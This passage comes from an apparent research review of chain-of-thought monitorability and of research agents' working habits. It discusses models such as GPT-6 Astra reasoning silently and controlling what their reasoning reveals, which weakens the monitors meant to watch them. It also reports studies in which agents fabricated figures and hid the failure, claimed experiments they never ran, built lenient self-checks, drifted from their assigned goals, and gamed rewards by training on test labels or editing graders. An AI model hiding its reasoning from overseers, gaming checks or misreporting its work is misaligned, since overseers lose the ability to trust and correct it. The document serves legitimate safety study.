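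When a hint barely affects a model's answers, the monitor has almost nothing to detect, so changes in the score are largely noise. This happened in one of OpenAI's toy tests, where the score fell during o3's training as the behaviour nearly disappeared. Xiong and colleagues therefore counted only interventions that changed the model's output in at least 5% of cases. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (April 2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of their datasets, along with a new method of filtering out interventions that have little effect.

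OpenAI's experiment on model size was more worrying. A larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its thinking can take place before any text appears. The researchers trained models whose pretraining computation varied about a hundredfold, gave each the same reinforcement learning, and compared them at equal levels of ability. In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. A developer who chooses the smaller model has to use more computing and accept slightly lower ability, a trade-off OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

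An overseer could also improve the monitor. OpenAI found that a monitor usually improved when it reasoned for longer, and improved faster when it could see the agent's chain of thought. Asking the agent a follow-up question, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", helped too, mostly because the agent's reasoning about the question revealed more than its answer. But a weak monitor may be unable to follow a strong agent's reasoning, however long it spends. In a March 2026 comparison by Roytburg and colleagues, the most accurate of 12 models ranked 11th at helping weaker ones continue a solution. This gives some reason to worry, although continuing a solution is a different task from detecting misbehaviour.

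The most encouraging result of early 2026 came from *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*. The paper measures *controllability*, a model's ability to follow explicit instructions about what its reasoning may contain while it solves a real task, such as an instruction not to name the method it is using. This is an indirect measure of a model's ability to hide its reasoning. Current models seem to lack reasons to hide anything, so researchers cannot easily observe deliberate concealment. But a model that cannot keep a topic out of its reasoning when asked is unlikely to manage it for purposes of its own.

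OpenAI reported in March that its models were poor at controlling their chain of thought. Larger models had more control, but control was lower with longer reasoning and with more training after pretraining. On this evidence, developers could expect reinforcement learning to help keep the chain of thought candid and larger model size to make it less candid.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

In OpenAI's standard tests, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning had. The results appear in the monitorability section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that OpenAI published with the model in September. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main results.

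Results varied considerably between tests, and Astra remained almost perfectly monitorable in some. Part of the overall decline came from Astra writing less, and its reasoning still gave monitors enough information when it was long. Monitors that saw only its actions did better than they had with earlier models. OpenAI's monitoring system reads both reasoning and actions, so it lost less than a monitor that depends on reasoning alone.

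Astra had much more control over its reasoning than earlier models. When its reasoning ran to about 1,000 tokens (750 to 1,250), it followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol at the same length. According to the review, comparing the models at equal length understates the difference, because Astra can do more reasoning in the same number of tokens. Astra could also make its reasoning less revealing on request, but it seemed unable to make it more revealing, so an overseer can't recover the lost information just by asking the model to show more of its reasoning.

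OpenAI wrote that further declines of this kind would soon make it much less confident that it can detect many forms of misbehaviour. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote more bluntly in *An Alien Mind* that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

The cause is in dispute. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the decline to a jump in the model's intelligence and ruled out direct pressure on the chain of thought and changes to the model's architecture. According to the review, greater ability explains much of the decline, but the fall is too large to fit the earlier trend. The review also cites OpenAI's March results, which had linked more reinforcement learning with less control.

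One possible cause is recurrent depth, a design in which a model passes its internal state through some of its layers several times before it produces a token. This lets the model think more without writing more text. Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, and OpenAI believes that the effect on monitoring has been minimal. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how design choices of this kind affect monitoring. The review also suggests that pretraining data may now include many discussions of how AI companies monitor reasoning, though it has no direct evidence that this affected Astra.

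OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) offers a more systematic explanation, using no-CoT capability and controllability as indirect measures of monitorability. It finds that no-CoT capability improves with some architectural changes and as a base model (a model straight after pretraining) gets better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

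This is compatible with the December finding that reinforcement learning did not lower the score. A model can gain the ability to shape its reasoning without using that ability, and ordinary tests would then show no change. The conflict with the March finding is harder to explain. The effect of reinforcement learning may depend on the model, the amount of training or what the model learned beforehand, so a developer should measure it for each new model.

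OpenAI's finding about model-written text complicates efforts to teach agents research procedure. Few records of human research include the failed attempts, so some developers train on records of agents at work. Such records could teach an agent a more complete procedure, but if the finding applies to them, the training could also make the agent better able to choose what its own record shows. The finding concerns model-generated data in general, and whether it holds for research records is an open question.

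### How much a model can do without writing

In December 2026, AISI, which tests new models before their release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes. These times measure how hard the problems are for people, and the model itself may answer in seconds.

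An earlier estimate by AISI, which OpenAI included in Astra's system card, was about 30 minutes. It came with a warning that some of the test problems might have been in Astra's training data. This matters more for a test without written reasoning than for most others, because a model that remembers an answer doesn't need to reason. AISI also had little time for the test. OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

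The jump looks unusual beside the measurements in Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covers 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 sets of questions. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take people about three minutes 50% of the time. That time horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. At the same pace, going from six minutes to 40 would take about two years and nine months. The comparison is loose, because Redwood tested many subjects besides mathematics and did not time the same people. But even if contamination inflated AISI's figure by half, Astra would still be far above what earlier models could do.

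A research agent's no-CoT capability, meaning how much it can work out without writing its reasoning down, limits how far apart its written steps can be. If a project would take a person ten hours and the agent can do at most six minutes' worth of thinking between notes, the record must contain at least 100 steps. If the agent can do 40 minutes' worth, the record may contain as few as 15. Real projects don't divide this neatly, but the calculation shows how the gaps can grow while every written step remains clear and true. Byrnes's objection to process supervision was about these gaps.

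In the careful leaf-disease run, the agent noticed that two diseases cause similar spots, wrote down two explanations and chose a quick test for each. A person might need half an hour for this. An agent that could do it all without writing it down might go straight from the misclassified photographs to training on larger images. The experiment would be just as sensible, but the trajectory would contain an action and a score with no reason, like the search run's. An overseer could no longer use the written record to tell the two methods apart.

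AISI's problems have definite answers, though, and choosing what to investigate is a different skill from solving them. A model that is good at solving math problems without writing out its reasoning may still need to write a lot to plan an experiment. However well it reasons, it also has to run experiments to get information it doesn't have at the start. Its tool calls leave a record of what it chose to do, but its reasons for those choices are more likely to go unrecorded.

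According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But the institute sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, so the problem extends beyond OpenAI.

### Better prediction and unwritten reasoning

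OpenAI's November study measured how well base models predict text by their perplexity. Perplexity comes directly from the imitation objective L(θ), the sum of the log-probabilities that a model assigns to the n tokens of a text:

perplexity = exp(−L(θ)/n)

A model that gave every token in a text a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4, and one that gave every token 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2. Lowering perplexity on a text is therefore the same as raising the imitation objective on it. If people wrote the text and it is new to the model, lower perplexity means the model has become better at imitating what people write.

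draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence that a base model's perplexity is strongly correlated with the no-CoT capability of the models that developers later make from it. The post argues that better perplexity consistently makes models more able to work without putting their reasoning into words, and that designs such as recurrent depth can add to the effect. It asks all leading developers to publish the relationship between the two, as OpenAI has done.

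A likely reason is that people leave much of their reasoning out of what they write. Suppose a textbook asks for 17 × 24 and prints the answer, 408, on the same line. The author worked it out elsewhere, but a model predicting the line has to find the answer without writing any steps. Training heavily penalizes giving the right answer a low probability, so it rewards the model for doing the multiplication silently. Similarly, when a proof skips five lines of algebra or a paper reports which explanation survived without describing the ones that failed, the model learns to produce the result without writing out the reasoning behind it.

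The training objective scores only the tokens a model outputs, so the model's internal computation doesn't have to resemble a person's. This is why Claude could learn to add 36 and 59 by one method and describe another.

Imitating researchers' text more closely can reduce an agent's need to keep a written record of its reasoning. This conflicts with the case for imitation, which assumes that closer imitation will leave a record that is easier to check. An agent that writes down less might even be more human-like, since experienced researchers skip steps that a student would write down and often cannot explain afterwards how they saw the answer.

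The evidence does not establish how strong this effect is. Models with lower perplexity are usually larger and trained on more data, so the correlation alone cannot show that better prediction causes the improvement in silent reasoning. Perplexities from different companies are also hard to compare, because they depend on the test text and on how each model divides it into tokens. A cleaner experiment would vary the training text while keeping the model's size and design fixed. If the explanation above is right, training on text that leaves out the working should improve silent reasoning more than training on equally difficult text that includes it.

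A model that can reason silently may still write out all its reasoning unless a length penalty or a user's low reasoning-effort setting leads it to write less. Astra's shorter reasoning is consistent with this, but its developers have not shown that this is the cause.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports that further training after pretraining can restore monitorability that a model has lost. A developer who relies on imitation alone lacks this correction, and each improvement in prediction may let the agent leave out a little more of what an overseer would want to read.

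## How agents' research runs differ from people's

An agent's trajectory records its actions as well as its chain of thought. The agent may not write down all its reasons, but it has to issue a command to run an experiment. Researchers can therefore compare agents' actions with people's, even when they doubt what the agents write.

### The same steps, done with code

The most direct comparison covers computer work in general. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave 16 tasks to 48 freelance professionals and four agents. The tasks included modelling stock prices, checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. Three professionals did each task, using whatever software they liked. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of OpenHands, one with GPT-4o and one with Claude Sonnet 4.

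A recording program saved each person's mouse and keyboard actions, with screenshots. An average human record had 981 actions even after software had merged runs of keystrokes, while an average agent record had about 34, because an agent can write a whole file in one action. To make such different records comparable, Wang and colleagues turned each one into a workflow:

1. Software cut the record wherever the screen changed sharply, for instance when the worker moved from a browser to a code editor.
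2. A language model merged neighbouring pieces with the same purpose, such as widening a column and putting its header in bold.
3. The model described the goal of each piece in plain language and grouped small goals under larger ones, up to the whole task.
4. For each pair of workflows, a model matched the steps that served the same purpose, and people corrected the matches.

Human and agent workflows shared 83.0% of their steps, and 99.8% of the matched steps came in the same order. The share was about the same, 84.0%, between people who worked without AI tools.

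Agents' and people's steps agree less when they are compared in finer detail. Some of the broad agreement comes from the task itself, since anyone who makes slides from a messy spreadsheet has to clean the data before plotting it. In a more detailed comparison, agents' steps matched 34.9% of the steps of people who also wrote programs, but only 7.1% of the steps of people who did not. Agents used programs for 93.8% of their work, including visual design, where people used drawing tools and looked at the result as they went. Wang and colleagues noticed that skilled workers checked intermediate results more often when a program had produced them, since a person who edits by hand sees each change as it happens.

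The agents were about 88% faster than people, but their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower, and some of them hid their failures. One task was to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. An agent that could not read the bills made up plausible numbers, saved them as an Excel file and never mentioned it, even in its reasoning. Another agent had trouble extracting figures from company reports that the user had supplied, so it used reports it found on the web instead.

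The workflow software also did not catch the invented figures. It repeated the agent's own description of the step, which was writing a script to extract data from the receipts. A reviewer comparing workflows could match this step with the one in which a person read the bills. Current models read scanned documents far better than the models in this study did, but a description of a step can still differ from what the agent did. When the researchers gave the agent a person's workflow to imitate, it went through the bills one at a time and got the figures right.

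### Scoring the course of a run

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, examined long runs on machine learning and programming problems. Seven models attempted 36 tasks three times each, with between two and 12 hours per attempt. Each task started from a working but deliberately poor solution. An automatic verifier scored the agent's version from 0 to 1, relative to that starting point and to an expert's solution. The agents also had to save their work after every round, so the researchers could trace the score through the run. They calculated three process scores from these records, without asking a language model for its opinion:

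- **Solution framing** rewards a run for reaching a high score and for reaching it early. It uses the best score so far, so later failures do not cancel an earlier discovery.
- **Execution** measures how often a change runs and gives correct results, with a deduction for build errors along the way.
- **Feedback control** combines how much of its best score the run keeps at the end with how fully and quickly the agent recovers when a change makes the result worse.

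All seven models were good at execution, with scores from 0.880 to 0.967. Framing scores were lower, from 0.473 to 0.612, and feedback control scores ranged from 0.772 to 0.928. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on final results, framing and execution. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar final results (0.663 and 0.652) and identical framing scores, but GPT-5.5 was better at execution (0.958 against 0.889) and Gemini at feedback control (0.920 against 0.858).

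More detailed measurements show how the models got there:

| Model | Best score reached | Share of it reached in the first round | Share of remaining room filled later | Share of best score kept | Recovery after setbacks | Rounds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.757 | 53% | 53% | 98% | 71% | 11.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.687 | 46% | 51% | 96% | 70% | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.680 | 45% | 47% | 96% | 61% | 10.1 |
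| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.667 | 84% | 17% | 99% | 32% | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.623 | 64% | 33% | 80% | 54% | 4.9 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.575 | 58% | 29% | 96% | 52% | 5.4 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 0.573 | 53% | 34% | 93% | 53% | 5.2 |

Gemini's high score for feedback control is misleading. It did most of its work in the first round and stopped after two or three rounds, so it had few setbacks, and it recovered poorly from those. LongCat-2.0 had the highest feedback control score, for much the same reason. Agents had the most trouble with feedback when developing models, the category the leaf classifier would belong to. Their changes in that category almost always ran, with an execution score of 0.985, but feedback control averaged only 0.743.

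Li and colleagues also tested whether agents learn anything during a run. Around the midpoint, they restarted each agent with its current solution but without its memory, notes or code comments. They compared the next version it saved with the one it saved when it kept all three. Keeping them raised the next score for six of the seven models, by between 0.036 for Opus and 0.145 for LongCat-2.0, and lowered Kimi's by 0.013. So earlier results usually affect what an agent tries next, as they did in the careful leaf-disease run. In some cases the effect was harmful, because the agent held on to a conclusion it had reached too early.

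The researchers reviewed the best solutions for each model and task, 252 in all, and judged only three to be novel. The largest group, 111 solutions, combined known techniques, and 16 solutions exploited a shortcut in the evaluation.

Nobody took these three measurements on people, so they cannot show how far agents are from human practice. They also depend on the verifier's scores. The search run on the leaf classifier could do well on all three, because its best score would rise early, nearly every variant would run, and it would keep the best one. A developer can use the measurements to find where a run did poorly, but an overseer cannot tell from them whether the agent had a reason for its experiments.

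### Evidence that agents collect and ignore

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents reason from their results by running GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. In one task, the agent had to identify metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching for colours and solids. The sample was limited, so each test had to be informative.

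A language model labelled each step in a sample of runs as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment to a hypothesis. It then linked steps that depended on one another. If an agent proposes silver, tests for it, gets the wrong colour and drops the idea, the links form a loop from hypothesis to test to update. If no later step refers to the colour, the agent has ignored its evidence. On 25 runs that people also labelled, the model's labels matched theirs 95.7% of the time.

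Agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and left a claim untested in 53%. They revised a belief in response to contradictory evidence in only 26%, and used several independent tests on one hypothesis in 7%. These figures count the runs in which a pattern appeared, so they do not show how much of the evidence a typical agent ignored. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents reason the same way whatever the task requires. In their data, however, agents ignored evidence in 82% of runs on routine procedures but in 60% of runs where they had to form and test hypotheses, which suggests a little more flexibility.

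Showing an agent the opening steps of a successful run helped with routine procedures, but on the hypothesis-driven tasks it helped only when the agent received nearly the whole solution. The model's measured reasoning ability explained 41.4% of the variation in success, while the scaffold explained 1.5%, although the two scaffolds differed mainly in how the model expressed its actions.

The study has no human baseline, and chemists also ignore inconvenient results. Its labels also depend on what an agent writes, so an agent that changes its mind without writing so and then runs a better test would count as never having updated. As models get better at reasoning without writing, this method will count more evidence as ignored, even if agents use evidence just as well as before.

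In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an ordinary agent went from hypotheses to tests to evidence without ever stating a belief and then revising it. The paper's proposed remedy is a protocol in which the agent records how probable it thinks each hypothesis is, both when it proposes the hypothesis and after all the evidence is in. A reader can then see which results changed the agent's mind. But when hypotheses the agent considered likely survive, the record doesn't show whether the agent judged them well or didn't test them hard enough.

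### Changing the evidence

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove that a single run can't show whether an agent's answer depends on the data. Two agents can produce the same trajectory and answer from the same data even if only one of them would have changed its answer had the data been different. Telling them apart requires running them on changed data.

Zhang and Li did this for 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. For each question they chose a statistic that determines which answer the data support, such as the cell type in which a gene is most active. They then made one version of the data that kept the evidence but shuffled and renamed things, one that removed the evidence, and one that reversed it so that a different answer was right. The same agent worked on every version in a fresh run. They call a correct answer grounded in the evidence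 if the agent:

1. gives the right answer on the original data;
2. changes its answer, or says that the data cannot decide, when the evidence is missing;
3. switches to the newly supported answer when the evidence points the other way.

Agents running Claude models were right 95% of the time on the original data, but only 41% of their attempts met all three conditions. They could answer 83% of the questions without any data. In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene that identifies a certain type of cell. The agent noticed that the gene was missing and chose it anyway, as "the only option left".

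When the evidence was missing, agents said it was missing in 35% of runs, and in 84% of those they still gave the original answer. When the evidence supported a different answer, they switched to it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. The most accurate agents were not the best grounded. Claude Sonnet 5 got every question right, but only 31% of its attempts were grounded, compared with 56% for the smaller and less accurate Claude Haiku 4.5.

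The agents could do the analysis, since the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93% when Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes. The agents' prior knowledge of the genes had apparently interfered with their use of the data. A biologist might also distrust data that contradict a well-known fact, but would be expected to say so. In most runs that kept the old answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. The multiple-choice format also contributed to the problem. Offering "the data are insufficient" as an option more than halved the credit that agents received for answers without evidence.

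Reviewers can make the problem worse. Language models that judged condensed records of the runs gave higher scores to agents that ignored reversed evidence, because the judges were comparing answers with the original key. They did much better when Zhang and Li told them to grade whether the answer followed from the data. An overseer of the leaf classifier could run a similar test by deliberately mislabelling some photographs. If the agent still reports that a sample of labels looks sound, its inspection had no effect on its report.

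### Settling early

Those questions had known answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers to see how agents handle questions that take people months. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers. This is one of the few studies in which people and agents worked on the same research question, although the reviewers knew which paper came from an AI and had a stake in their own approach.

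The agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering with little help. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and started from hypotheses similar to the authors'. Both papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents differed from the authors most in how they explored. One agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, when the first method had given some positive results. Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset and gave it up when the test failed, so they ended with their weakest ideas. One author objected that an agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after a few had failed.

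A second copy of the model reviewed each draft. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but did not change the research design. They also lost track of explicit instructions on exploration time, reviews and page limits. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold had nearly all the same problems.

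Agents show similar habits in other long runs. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), independent agents working on the same task levelled off at very different scores, and much more computing did not close the gaps. Some seemed to keep refining an early idea while others had found better ones. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a programme in which the agent made quick gains, then spent a long time trying plausible variations that almost never helped. Progress resumed only after the agent was allowed new kinds of action. That case study attributes the preference for small, safe steps mainly to the workflow around the model, whereas Ríos-García and colleagues attribute it mainly to the model itself.

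The newest agents still have trouble judging their own work. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, on problems that scientists had chosen and nobody had published on. None of the 135 submissions met every condition the scientists set, and 114 failed an integrity check. In 90, the paper did not match its code, and 68 claimed work the agent had not done.

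The researchers read 64 of the trajectories and found lenient self-checking in 58. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments at two settings but wrote a program that launched them at only one. It then built its completion check from that program's list, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments had never started. A reviewer skimming the trajectory would see a plan, experiments and a check, which is what good human procedure looks like. In 34 trajectories, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and reported the shortfall without trying to fix it.

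GPT-6 Astra did best on integrity, passing on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none. Yet OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessors. An agent's reports can apparently become more accurate while its reasoning becomes less informative. The integrity results need some caution because Lee and colleagues also used Astra as the judge.

### Drift within a run

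An agent can also start well and gradually stray from its task. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this drift with a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. As it traded, it received news and emails that pressured it to pursue profit but never told it to change its goal.

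The researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure. Let φ be the share of the available money that the agent invested in line with its goal:

drift = φ(without pressure) − φ(with pressure)

If an agent puts 80% of its money into suitable companies without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A negative difference counts as zero. A second measure covers inaction, such as failing to sell shares that no longer fit the goal.

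All four models drifted from their assigned goal to some extent. Firmer instructions helped a great deal when the agent only had to resist pressure, but less when it had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the agents pursued profit, the more they drifted afterwards, and they were more likely to keep shares that conflicted with their goal than to buy new ones that did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly through more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading.

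To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift grew with the number of replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. Research often requires the same change of direction. An agent might spend hours raising a validation score and then have to ask whether the score still measures what the user wanted, when almost all of its history consists of trying to raise that score.

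Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and found almost no drift in any of them. But many of them kept drifting when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Some identified the correct goal but still failed to sell the wrong shares. An agent that takes over a research project could therefore continue the previous agent's mistakes. This inherited drift varied a good deal in a second setting, a simulated emergency room. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found a related weakness in coding agents, which increasingly broke their instructions when the pressure appealed to a value such as privacy or security.

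Drift also occurs when nobody applies pressure. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that each additional function an agent wrote in a session was associated with about 5.6% lower odds of following a given instruction. The decline was uneven, but at a constant rate, an agent that initially complied 90% of the time would comply about 74% of the time after 20 more functions. The researchers noticed the decline only when they looked through their data.

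*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares an agent's tool calls with the usual sequence for a task. An unusual call raised the chance of another on the next step by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. Unusual calls built up gradually over a run, and no single early mistake explained the failures. An imitator's errors compound in a similar way once it leaves the situations its demonstrators reached. However, research sometimes needs an unusual step, so an overseer who stopped every unusual call would also stop some good ideas.

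### When reward hacking begins

Some runs end in reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 38 tasks with ordinary instructions that neither invited nor forbade cheating. Each model had one attempt per task, limited to 40 turns or an hour. An evaluator read the whole trajectory, and separate checks recorded whether the agent had opened hidden labels, changed the grading program or hard-coded an answer.

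Agents hacked the reward in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and in 2.9% on narrow tasks that required a specific working program. Every model did it on at least three tasks. One open-ended task was to certify a model's performance, and every agent that attempted it built its own evaluation and graded itself. On another, agents trained a text classifier on the test labels. The kind of task mattered much more than the model. Open-ended tasks leave more of the evaluation to the agent, and people most want research agents for these tasks.

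The researchers tried to date the start of the hacking in 57 of these runs and succeeded in 51. The median start was 71% of the way through, or around turn 28 in a 40-turn run. In 27 runs the hacking followed something the agent had come across, such as exposed labels or a lax scoring rule, and in the other 24 it came out of the agent's recorded reasoning. An overseer who read only the first half of a typical run would have seen ordinary research. The hacking may start late in a run partly because an agent that has found a way to pass has little reason to continue, so the run ends soon afterwards.

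Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant reward hacking in their six-day runs. Their agents dropped attractive claims, reported negative results instead, and supplied code to reproduce every figure. They had no automatic score to exploit and had been told that their work would be judged as a conference paper. The two findings are compatible if agents cheat mostly when they have a measurable target, but two research questions are too few to establish that.

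### The same agent, before and after

None of these studies isolates the effect of outcome rewards on research procedure. To do that, the same overseers would have to score runs from the same agent before and after outcome training. Li and colleagues compare seven finished models that differ in data, size and design as well as in the amount of reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues compare agents with people, who differ from language models in far more than their training. The finding that hacking starts late in a run concerns drift within the run, and an agent could have had a tendency to drift before any reinforcement learning.

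The Faraday tests come closer because they covered the same model before and after reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded good procedure as well as good results. OpenAI tracked o3's monitorability during training, but on test problems rather than whole research projects.

In such an experiment, the reviewers should not know which version of the agent produced a trajectory. Training would probably also make the agent more accurate, so reviewers might find fewer errors in later trajectories because there were fewer to find. Planting the same errors in early and late trajectories would help show whether errors had also become harder to find.

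## What it costs to hold agents to a set workflow

When agents settle on an early idea or ignore their own evidence, an obvious remedy is to write the steps of good research into the scaffold and make the agents follow them. An overseer would then also know what to expect at each point in the record. The usual objection is that agents will perform better if they can choose how to work. Anthropic faced this question in 2026 while building agents to do alignment research.

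### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The agents had to find a training method that makes the strong model much better than the weak one. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

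Both models were small enough to train in under two hours. On the main task, they judged which of two chat responses people would prefer. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's performance, "student" is the strong model's performance after training on the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

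Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. They then ran nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents in parallel. Each agent had its own isolated workspace, and all nine shared a forum for findings and a store of code. The agents could submit predictions to a server for scoring as often as they liked. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method scored 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

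The agents had advantages in this comparison. They worked far more hours, and they could invent methods while the people tuned existing ones. Unlimited scoring also let them choose methods by their results on the test data, as the search run did with the leaf photographs. Results on new data are therefore more informative. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging computer code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but worsened results on code.

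Wen and colleagues also used Anthropic's own training system to try one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4. The method improved results by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they read the model's preferences too crudely, and they tested only one method this way.

### A script that did worse than none

While developing these agents, Wen and colleagues tried a fixed workflow in which the agent had to propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a quick test of it, train in full, analyse the results and start again. Agents with no prescribed workflow did better. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, agents following the fixed workflow rushed through planning and into full training. Agents without one designed a small experiment to test the assumption, and trained in full only if it held. The researchers compare this to the way experts work.

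The finding comes from development logs, in which Wen and colleagues saw the same pattern across many runs. They describe it as "not validated at full scale" and give no scores for the two kinds of agent. In its summary, Anthropic says too much structure hurt the agents' progress "badly", which is hard to assess without numbers.

One interpretation is that any imposed procedure lowers performance, because an agent that must take the prescribed step cannot take a better one. Another is that this script copied researchers' practice poorly. Researchers move back and forth between exploring and testing, and they try to find out early whether an idea is worth pursuing. A quick test of code usually shows only that the program runs. An agent following the script on the leaf classifier could decide to try larger images, confirm that its program started, and use up the whole training budget before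 learning whether larger images helped. In the careful run, the agent trained a small classifier first.

The poor-copy interpretation fits the reported behaviour better, because the free agents did well by following a human habit. If it is right, the script made the agents less like human researchers, and agents without it could use a procedure they had already learned. But the logs cover only one script and no script, so we can't tell from them whether agents with a better script would have matched the free agents. An experimenter could test this by requiring agents to run a small test of their main assumption before any full training run and leaving everything else to them.

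*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. An agent had to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 to teach a model to answer questions about images. It had ten attempts per session, and the score was the trained model's average on eight tests. Some agents worked freely. Others had to write an observation, a hypothesis, the expected effect and a minimal change before each attempt, citing concrete evidence. A third group had to choose a published method each time, explain why it applied and adapt it.

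| What the agent had to do | Mean score | Best score | Attempts based on evidence | Shallow attempts | Attempts using a new kind of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work freely | 33.7 | 34.0 | 57% | 47% | 27% |
| Write an observation and hypothesis | 32.9 | 33.3 | 91% | 9% | 34% |
| Adapt a published method | 34.0 | 34.9 | 100% | 0% | 67% |

The model scored 28.8 before this training and 37.1 after training on the full pool. Free agents recovered 59% of that gain, and agents that had to write hypotheses recovered 49%. The agents that wrote hypotheses left the kind of record an overseer would want, but their best attempt only adjusted how many examples came from each source, perhaps because they were instructed to make a minimal change. Agents that had to adapt published methods explored more widely, and one of them found the best strategy in the comparison, although fewer of their attempts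 raised the score.

A language model labelled the attempts, and it would naturally rate an agent higher if that agent had been told to cite evidence. Kang and colleagues argue that the requirements also changed what agents tried, and the last column supports this for the agents adapting published methods. Optional advice had less effect. Agents given a list of strategies mentioned more of them in their plans, but usually kept making low-effort changes to the same one. Kang and colleagues warn against concluding that more structure is always better, since each set of requirements combined several elements.

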